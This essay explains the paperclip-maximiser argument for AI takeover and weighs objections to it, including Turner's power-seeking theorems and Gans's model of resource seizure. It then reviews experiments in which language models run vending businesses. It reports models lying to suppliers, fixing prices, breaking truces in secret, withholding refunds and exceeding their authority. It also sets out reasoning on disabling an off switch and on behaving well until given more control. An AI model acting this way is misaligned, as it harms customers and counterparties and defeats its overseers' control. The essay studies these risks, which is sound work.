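Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the score of that state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onward. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that score whatever it does next. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front turns the long-run total into an average per step.

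Having power is different from seeking it. Suppose an agent can reach any of five outcomes, each equally likely to be the one that best serves its goal. One outcome is being switched off, and the other four require the agent to stay on. Staying on therefore serves its goal best in four cases out of five, even though the agent attaches no special value to being on.

The proof does not require the five outcomes to be equally likely. If being off has the highest score, swapping its score with that of any other outcome produces a scoring in which staying on is best. There are four possible swaps, so for every scoring that favours switching off there are four that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when the options following one action contain a copy of the options following another, most reward functions make it optimal to take the action that keeps more options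 open. They showed that many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have this symmetry.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions, including a finite model world and an agent that pursues its reward perfectly. The tendency to head for the larger set of final outcomes holds for an agent that maximises its average reward over the very long run, but may not hold for one that gives more weight to early rewards. The theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and an agent rewarded only for being off would switch itself off. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to trained, real-world systems for later work, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. The model treats people only as part of the environment, with fixed odds of responding in one way or another, so an agent's tendency to keep its options open there does not establish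 that a real system would seize the steel industry.

Garfinkel distrusts arguments that count possible designs. If a plane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements leave at least one open, yet airlines fly with them all closed. The outcome depends on how engineers arrive at a design and whether that process favours the benign ones. Similarly, it does not matter much that most reward functions favour staying on if developers do not choose reward functions at random. But developers cannot check an AI's goal by looking at the model, as they could check a window, and as Thorstad acknowledges, a system with a bad goal may have reasons to hide it. Garfinkel's point therefore removes one reason to expect bad goals without giving much assurance of good ones.

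The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has attacked the same step using decision theory. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that if an agent's basic desires are random, they bias it towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* replies that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever it wants, so it always has some reason to remove that ability. This reply does not depend on how likely different goals are. But the paper concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

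A small example shows how much that concession gives away. An AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips today, with a 1% chance that its owner stops it before it makes any:

leaving the owner's switch alone = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

It could disable the switch, but there is a 5% chance that the owner catches it in the act and shuts it down:

disabling the switch = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

The AI would rather the switch did not exist, but it leaves the switch alone. If its chance of being caught were 0.5%, it would tamper with the switch.

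Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom treats two claims as one: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that an agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish this strongest claim.

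Tarsney's doubt about prediction also applies here. Someone choosing between a large inheritance and a seat on the planning committee can't say which gives more power without knowing what the power is for, so an observer can't predict their choice from a general preference for power.

The remaining claim describes a tendency. Resources and freedom from interference would help a great many agents, and would help a single-minded maximiser more than most. How far an agent goes to get them depends on what else it values and what it would risk by trying.

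### Whether the AI could get the resources

The usual argument for the fourth premise is that a superintelligence would find a way. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to think AI would not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is decent evidence that an AI could become much cleverer than people, but weaker evidence that it could get hold of their property, because a Go program starts every game with the same access to the board as its opponent.

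The economist Joshua Gans (2017) addresses property in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a model called a jungle economy, in which there are no laws and the stronger can take everything from the weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. Gans calls this proof trivial, and it is roughly a mathematical version of the paperclip story.

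Gans then drops the assumption that the AI starts out strong. His AI begins with no resources or power, and must use what it has already taken to become stronger. Suppose there are a hundred people, ranked by strength, with 10 units of resources each. The AI takes the weakest person's 10 units without using any resources, but needs 6 units to become strong enough to rob each further person. It gains a net 4 units from each of them and continues through all hundred. If the amount needed rises above 10 at the sixtieth person, the AI stops there and 41 people keep what they have. In this model, a takeover depends on whether each robbery yields more than the AI uses to become strong enough for it, and on the first robbery requiring no resources. Gans remarks that philosophers usually explain that first step by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades services with them.

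In the paper's main argument, Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power quickly it must switch on an AI whose goal is power. But this new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want the same resources for something else. The paperclip AI would be in the same position as the humans who built it, and would lose its wire and its factory. If it is intelligent enough to foresee this, it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It would still switch on a research AI, which gains no power of its own and has the same reason not to build an AI that would. All the AIs then remain too weak to steal resources, so they trade for them. In a 2017 blog post on the same idea, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans wrote that if the control problem is fundamental, "we are all in it together".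 Gans first circulated the model as a working paper, and *AI & Society* published it in 2026.

The legal scholar Peter Salib similarly argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI would have reason to fear the result of improving itself. Standard accounts assume that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

Gans considers two replies. The first is that the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of fetching resources for paperclips. He answers that the offspring could never be quite sure its job was finished, so it would stay switched on and keep gathering power just in case, using resources that its parent wanted for paperclips. This is the same problem as Bostrom's endless recounting, except that here it harms the paperclip AI.

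Gans was more worried by his other reply, that an AI might become more powerful by improving itself while keeping its original goal, without creating a separate AI. He says that his paper cannot rule this out, and that if it is possible the danger returns. Salib concedes less. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, posted as petersalib, he argued that an AI that rewrites its own code also risks ending up with a different goal, and that the new version would not want to change back. An AI might be able to spot the change just before it happened, but probably only if it could rigorously monitor the relevant parts of its own workings.

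Another objection, from a reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI and the paperclip problem*, is that the AI already has code for its goal and could copy it into its successor, which should be much easier than turning human values into code. A second reader replied that having code for a goal doesn't mean that code is a separate part that can be removed and reused. The reply looks right for today's language models, since they contain no written statement of their goal. But a system might also gain power by running faster or in more copies, which need not change its goal.

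The strongest objection in that discussion concerns gambling. Suppose the AI can stay in its factory and make a billion paperclips, or build a successor that has a 1% chance of sharing its goal and would then make 10²⁴ of them:

staying put = 10⁹

building the successor = 0.01 × 10²⁴ = 10²²

A maximiser that values every paperclip equally builds the successor even though the gamble will probably fail. It has no reason to wait for someone else to solve the problem, because no one else wants paperclips. Gans avoids this conclusion only by treating the loss as certain. An AI with a target of a million paperclips would never take such a gamble. The restraint Gans describes is therefore more believable in an AI with modest aims than in the paperclip maximiser he built the model to analyse.

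People may also start the improvement themselves. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are starting to pursue AI that designs better AI, although many people involved have doubts. A developer can order a more powerful successor even if the present model does not have the goal of building one. When Conitzer asked an ordinary AI service to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, the service did so after a single request. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, and so posed no threat to that system.

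Gans's column for general readers, VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, is less optimistic than his model. It concludes that the greater risk may be a human who succeeds in building an AI with the goal of acquiring power. The model also does not cover an AI that is given resources. His AI starts with nothing, whereas a company that gives its AI a budget and a fleet of lorries has already taken the early steps for it. Gans thought the model showed how important control of resources is, and connected it with proposals to bar AIs from owning property.

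### Whether anyone would stop it

According to Russell, perhaps the most common response from AI researchers is "We can always just switch it off." He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of this too, and that people can no more rely on the switch than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison assumes what it should prove, because a person who controls the machine's power supply has an advantage over it that no Go player has over AlphaGo. But it does make clear that a switch is useless to people who can't tell when to press it, or who find that the machine now runs somewhere else.

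Garfinkel has a better reason for optimism. If AI improves gradually, people should see minor versions of a problem before they see a disastrous one. A paperclip AI would order far too much wire, or lie to the accounts department, years before any AI could take over a steelworks. Engineers would have time to work on the fault, and governments would have time to set up institutions. He contrasts this with the classic picture of a single system that leaps ahead of everything else, in which the first serious failure may leave no chance to correct it. MIRI's example of Go suggests that such a leap is possible, at least in a narrow field.

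So far Garfinkel seems to have been right about the warnings. Conitzer writes that several hacking incidents have left no doubt that today's AI poses a risk to cybersecurity, and that leading models have shown new safety failures in the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. But the companies are still pursuing self-improving AI. Garfinkel allowed for this too, citing climate change as a problem that people saw coming and did not deal with adequately. Steven Pinker's faith in the safety culture of advanced societies faces the same difficulty, and Russell cites Chernobyl against it.

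Competition is one reason companies might carry on after a warning. Conitzer describes a proposal to treat this competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. People at a meeting he attended in October 2026 disagreed about whether the description fits. If it does, several companies could all see the danger and none would stop.

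The people in charge may also fail to stop the AI because they can't tell whether it is safe. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against an AI system that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a far more capable one that rates its next version as safe. The premise that nobody stops the AI can therefore hold even if some people notice the danger, provided they have reasons to wait.

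### What a thought experiment can establish

Erik J. Larson objects to using thought experiments to argue about AI. His essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) places the paperclip maximiser in a long tradition of them, and its opening summary says that such exercises reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". The tradition includes some great successes. Isaac Newton saw an apple fall and wondered whether the same force held the Moon in its orbit, and the young Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light.

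Newton could compare his idea with the actual path of the Moon, but nobody has a paperclip maximiser to observe, so readers supply the missing details from what they already believe. Those who think of intelligence as an all-purpose power can easily imagine the factories spreading, while those who have dealt with practical obstacles such as planning permission find it harder. Larson gets support here from Carlsmith, who has noticed that the imagined AI, with its single aim of filling the universe with one ideal arrangement of matter, looks a lot like a total utilitarian, a philosopher's agent who would fill it with as much happiness as possible. The imagined AI may therefore owe more to its inventors' habits of thought than to anything about machines.

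Garfinkel has a similar worry. He hesitates to count the classic arguments as strong evidence because they rely on toy examples and on vague notions such as "optimisation power". Both men are right that a story can't establish how likely the catastrophe is. But one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. If somebody insists that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, a coherent description of a clever machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is a fair answer. Larson's complaint therefore does little to weaken the premise about arbitrary goals, which is only about what is possible. It does much more to weaken the premises about limitless pursuit and about getting hold of the world's resources, which rest mostly on intuition. Tests on actual models can replace some of that intuition, though they can't yet show what a superintelligence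 would do.

### The premise that restricting access targets

Suppose the owner of the paperclip factory lets the AI spend no more than £500 a day on wire and gives it no other account. The AI's goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, and more steel would still help. The limit affects only the fourth premise, that the AI can get the resources. Moving the off switch to a locked room also affects only that premise. It keeps the switch out of the AI's reach, but somebody still has to notice that something is wrong and press it.

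One premise may be enough, because the argument needs all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are:

without the restriction = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If restricting access cuts the chance that the AI can get the resources to 20%, and leaves the rest alone:

with the restriction = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 8%

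The owner gets this reduction without having to find out what the AI's goal is or settle the dispute about instrumental convergence. But the 20% has to cover everything the AI might obtain, including what it could get by persuading an employee or stealing a password. A spending limit on wire prevents neither. The figure also has to stay at 20%. If the factory does well and the owner raises the limit to £50,000, the AI will have a hundred times the budget to pursue the same goal.

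## What present AI systems do when told to maximise something

A spending limit on wire matters most if the AI would otherwise buy far too much of it. Researchers can test whether present systems behave like that, at least on a small scale. They put a language model in charge of some quantity, such as a stock of food or a bank balance, and let it take a long series of actions. They then check what it did to get more and whether it ever stopped. Models tested in 2025 often muddled their tasks and lost money. Several of those tested in 2026 made money and lied to do so.

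### Models that lose their balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether the worry about runaway maximisers applies to language models. They wrote four simple games and ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each game, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received a few numbers describing its situation and the reward for its last action, and replied with the amounts to take.

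In the easiest game, each model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly managed this. In another game, the models harvested food that grew back more slowly if they took too much. One model took too much and the other too little, but neither used up the supply.

The models did much worse when they had two levels to control. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level at step 31, then 20, then 25. The additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until they reached 325 units at step 99, when the level was 10,984 above its target. In another run, the model kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, then began raising one of them continually.

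In the last game, the model divided ten units a step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split. From step 11 to the end it put all ten units into the first good, and it finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a stock of either good is worth the square root of its size:

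what the model did = √1,076 + √154 ≈ 32.8 + 12.4 = 45.2

an even split = √615 + √615 ≈ 49.6

If every unit were worth the same, both plans would score 1,230, and the model would lose nothing by ignoring the second good. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training teaches models to add up scores this way. They also suggest that a model may start copying its own recent actions. Copying seems to fit the examples better, because a model that answers 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 325 appears to be counting in fives. In another run, GPT-4o mini split the ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, where it stayed.

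These runs only partly resemble the paperclip story. In the game with two levels, the reward fell as a level rose past its target, and GPT-4o mini could see this at every step. A paperclip maximiser would have stopped, because stopping scored more. GPT-4o mini carried on while its score got worse, so it was not maximising anything. A factory owner who let either system order wire would still end up with too much of it. But a spending limit would completely deal with GPT-4o mini's fault, because nothing in these runs suggests that the model would look for a way round it.

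The paper gives examples of failures but no overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, since a run that overdoes the first good cancels out a run that overdoes the second. That is a fair reason to avoid averages, but a count of failed runs would not have had this problem. Some runs went well to the end, and an explicit hint to balance the two goods helped a lot. The researchers did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, with models that were small even then, so the results are weak evidence about the systems companies use now.

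### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

Maximising a bank balance is like maximising paperclips because more is always better. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a bank balance to score models that run a simulated vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a single run takes more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Backlund and Petersson, who work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, chose a business partly because an AI would need to acquire capital in many of the dangerous scenarios people imagine.

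No single step was hard, but the models could not keep performing the steps reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs. Every model failed in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot what it had ordered or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. Running out of memory for earlier text did not seem to be the cause. As evidence about paperclip maximisers, this was fairly reassuring, since an AI that forgets its own orders is not close to being able to control the steel market.

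Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then tried a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the company's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. In the instructions, quoted in part by the software developer Simon Willison, the model owns a vending machine, has the task of making a profit and goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. It also must not order much more than the machine can hold, a limit that is missing from the paperclip story.

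The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could change prices at the checkout, search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, an office messaging program. It could not send real emails. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff also restocked the fridge.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees talked it into discount codes and free gifts. When one of them pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was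 offering them again within days. Its worst loss came from tungsten cubes. After a customer asked for one as a joke, Claudius bought them in quantity and sold them for less than it had paid.

One night at the end of March, it also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Nobody fully understands why this happened.

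An agent that put profit first would have sold the Irn-Bru and made $85. Anthropic thinks Claudius gave in to customers because it had been trained to be helpful. If so, that habit was stronger than its instruction to maximise profit. This counts against the idea that a model given a single target will sacrifice everything else to it, though the owner still had to pay for the cubes.

### What the second phase changed

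Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers, a proper web browser and a way to take payment before ordering goods. It could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the changes that helped most. Losing weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London.

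Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a good reason not to rely on one copy of a model to approve another copy's decisions.

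Customers could still talk Claudius into things. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents liked the idea. They planned to guarantee $0.65 a pound on 400 pounds and pay the customer the difference if the price rose. A rise to $1 would have cost the shop:

400 × ($1.00 − $0.65) = $140

Another staff member then told them that a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract, and Cash called it off. The sum was small because the shop was small. If the same two agents had been authorised to guarantee four million pounds of onions, they could have lost $1.4 million by the same reasoning.

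Claudius once responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay it offered, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage. After a dubious vote on what to name Seymour Cash, Claudius also announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

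Claudius could not make payments itself in either phase. Anthropic says it kept this restriction so that the agent would always check with a human before buying anything. The restriction did little to control sales, because Claudius could set prices and offer discounts without asking anyone, which was enough to let it give the stock away.

### Lying and price-fixing for a better balance

Models have since become much better at running the simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' harder version, which lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as suppliers who act against the model's interests. Each model's score is its average over five runs. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location and can email one another.

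Claude Opus 4.6 made far more money than its rivals in the solo test, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that it did so partly by avoiding refunds. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It sold competitors chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate for stock.

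Andon Labs saw similar conduct from two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did none of the rest. The conduct returned in June with Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

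In the most recent results, from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each ran simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street, and they emailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and that it made up rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers.

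A small example shows why a model might make a truce and then break it in secret. Suppose two machines share 100 customers a day for water that costs $1 a bottle. If both charge $3, each sells 50 bottles:

keeping the truce = 50 × $2 = $100

If one of them drops its price to $2.50 and takes every customer:

breaking the truce = 100 × $1.50 = $150

A machine that breaks a price agreement earns the extra $50 only until the other machine notices, so it gains by keeping the break secret. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi K3. The number of broken truces is a slightly odd measure of wrongdoing, though. Customers benefit when a machine breaks an agreement to keep prices up, so the deceit is more worrying than the price cut.

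Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, but unlike Opus 4.6, it did not promise refunds and then fail to pay them.

Without being told to, Opus 5 set up as a wholesaler and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is a modest case of instrumental convergence, since control over other people's supplies was useful for a goal that did not mention it. But plenty of human wholesalers have had the same idea, and it is a short step from selling snacks to supplying them to other sellers. Rodney Brooks expected that a clever program would understand the problems it was causing. Opus 5 did recognise at one point that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but this did not stop it from later moving towards similar arrangements.

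The financial results are less clear than the conduct. Vending Times reports $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the competition. TechFeed reports $11,181.87 as the model's average over five runs of the solo test and lists the competition balances separately. TechFeed is probably right, because the solo test had five runs and the competition had six.

It is also unclear how much of the money came from cheating. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, possibly because it was more honest, but Andon Labs offers a more mundane explanation. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and probably forgot more. It did better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. According to a podcast summary by dataqbs (2026), which is not a strong source, GPT-5.5 won one contest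 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending test, says that final results alone reveal little about why an agent did well or badly.

### Whether a real business would see the same behaviour

The task may partly explain this behaviour. The score counts only money, so a refund lowers it unless the simulated customer would have stayed away without one, and some lying is to be expected when lying raises the score. TechRepublic adds that an agent with a hard target and no good way to pass a problem to a person may learn that complaints do not matter. But Opus 4.8 had the same kind of target and mostly behaved, so the target can't be the whole explanation, and differences in training presumably matter too. The demand for profit is also realistic, since a deployer would give an AI sales manager roughly the same instruction.

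The models may also have identified the exercise as a simulation, in which case their deception may not predict how they would behave in real work. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported five days before Andon Labs published its results that, in the company's own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model might be honest in an ordinary audit and dishonest in a competition for money.

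Petersson, of Andon Labs, disputes the view that bad behaviour in a simulation is harmless if the model knows it is a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so reliably, and he is right that a deployer should not count on it. A model can mistake a simulation for reality or reality for a simulation, and one that lies to simulated suppliers would also lie to a real supplier it thought was simulated. Even in Anthropic's office, the distinction was not entirely clear, because Claudius noticed that some of what it had been told about its setup was untrue, such as the claim that it was using email when the channel was really Slack.

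Claude gave in easily to customers in the real office shop but put heavy pressure on its rivals in the simulated Arena. Comparing the two does not show why, because the office shop used older models and served colleagues who enjoyed asking for free things, while the Arena used newer models and had competitors who wanted the same sales. A fairer comparison would put the same model in both settings with the same instructions.

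The stakes in all these tests are tiny, which limits what we can conclude from either good or bad behaviour. Opus 5 could only misbehave through the actions available to it, which were sending emails, placing orders, setting prices and making deals. The reports do not describe it trying to stop anyone switching it off, but a vending simulation offers little reason or opportunity to do so. Tarsney's argument that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents close to near-absolute power would also lead us to expect little of it from an agent running a vending machine. An agent that cheats over a $3 bottle of water may or may not cheat when running a steelworks, where it would have more to gain but people would have more reason to watch it.

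Other researchers have begun to simulate larger businesses. *AutoVend* lists tests from 2026 in which an agent runs a supermarket, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Andon Labs is also giving its agents more real businesses to run. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and dataqbs reports that the company has since launched Andon Market, a physical shop managed entirely by AI. Customers who don't get a refund there can complain to someone other than the AI.

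## The case for keeping AI systems away from consequential resources

Opus 5 made up quotes and broke truces, but only in a simulation, so no real supplier or rival lost anything. Claudius lost real money, but its losses were limited to what a small office shop had. In both cases the damage depended on what the system had access to as well as on how it behaved. One practical answer to the paperclip story is therefore to keep AI systems away from consequential resources such as money, machinery and infrastructure.

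The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI can do great harm only through what it can reach.
2. People decide most of what it can reach.
3. People can limit its reach without knowing its goals.
4. Limiting its reach therefore lowers the risk now, while nobody has a reliable way to give an AI the right goals.

The claim about harm is hard to dispute, provided that "reach" includes the people an AI talks to. A plan to cover the Earth in factories hurts nobody until someone or something starts to build them. The claim about who decides is less secure and depends heavily on the word "most". It is about right for ordinary business software, since an employee has to create the agent's login, connect it to the bank and set its limits. It would be wrong for an AI that could get access to whatever it needed by persuading people or breaking into systems.

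The paperclip factory's limit of £500 a day on wire works without anyone knowing the AI's goals. If the AI tries to order £40,000 of wire, there are several possible causes. Its goal may be to make endless paperclips, it may have misread a decimal point, or it may be following an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice. The limit stops the order in all three cases, while a better goal would help only in the first. The owner still has to work out which resources are dangerous, but people understand bank accounts and presses far better than they understand an AI's goals.

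### Would anybody hand over control?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the paperclip story requires people to do something absurd. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now*, calls such stories "self-refuting" because they assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it "control of the universe without testing how it works". They also assume that the AI could transmute elements but couldn't understand a simple request. Russell's point that a machine may understand people without caring what they want addresses the objection about the AI, but it doesn't explain why people would give an untested machine so much control.

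Pinker also thinks an AI would make no progress without human help. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a faster microprocessor in an instant and then has to manufacture it. That takes fabrication plants, airlocks, filters, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker adds that an AI could not get such things unless people "worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world". But people could do much of this work without realising what it was for. Chip factories fill orders for customers their staff have never met, and each supplier would know only about its own order.

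He expects engineers to be careful with AI because they have become so careful about everything else. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and then changing rules and designs. This method, like Garfinkel's hope for early warnings, depends on small failures coming before a disastrous one.

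Pinker predicts that people will withhold control from AI systems. His prediction is a poor reason to relax, because it is reassuring only as long as they do so.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They say an organisation lets a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. They imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a robot with this flaw would never gain control of a steelworks.

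Self-driving cars give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, and it helped that regulators could take away their licences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, so social media companies had less reason to be careful. If an AI overpaid for wire, the invoice would make the mistake easier to trace, but it would be harder to establish the harm if the AI gradually made a firm dependent on one supplier.

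Another example in their essay shows how people can give a system access that its performance does not justify. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. The tests were misleading because they were too unlike the real work, not because the tool was deceptive.

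A system that behaves well in order to win more access is a harder problem. Suppose a careless robot has a 10% chance of misbehaving on any errand, while a patient one wants the steelworks and behaves perfectly until it gets it. After 50 errands:

chance that the careless robot has a clean record = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

chance that the patient robot has a clean record = 100%

Testing a robot on errands exposes almost every careless one, but not one that behaves well until it is given more control. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect lies. They may be right, but their answer relies on more than errands. A firm that promotes a robot because of its perfect record on errands therefore still has reason to limit what the robot can do in its new job.

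### Limiting power instead of trusting goals

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a broader argument that does not depend on AI systems behaving well in tests. They describe the danger in two steps. More capable systems gain more power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, and more power leads to people losing control of them. People could try to intervene at either step, by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful or by using alignment (techniques for making a system do what people intend) so that a powerful system does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence have given up too easily on limiting power and expect too much of alignment.

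One reason they doubt alignment is that a model often can't tell what its work is for. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, and the wording could be the same. They would therefore rather strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training than rely on the model to refuse. They expect many such defences to work against an AI with a bad goal as well as against a human criminal. They still credit alignment with making language models less harmful and commercially usable.

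Their optimism also depends on their forecast that AI probably won't become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, even if its capabilities increase indefinitely. If they are wrong, the people setting the limits will be at a disadvantage against the most capable systems. The limits would still be worth having against weaker systems, including those that merely make mistakes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reach a similar recommendation by looking at how much control people give up. In 2018, Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but in 2025 Mitchell and colleagues described it as a direct goal of several companies. They divide AI systems into five levels, which the right-hand column below applies to the paperclip factory.

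| Level | What the model decides | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises the wire stock |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It marks an order urgent or ordinary |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | It fills in an order form |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It keeps ordering until it judges the stock sufficient |
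| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | It writes a program to trade in steel |

At the first four levels, developers still control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to do this that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They drew on research papers, marketing material, surveys and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as privacy and safety. They classified the risks by reasoning and gave no accident rates to show how much riskier each level is.

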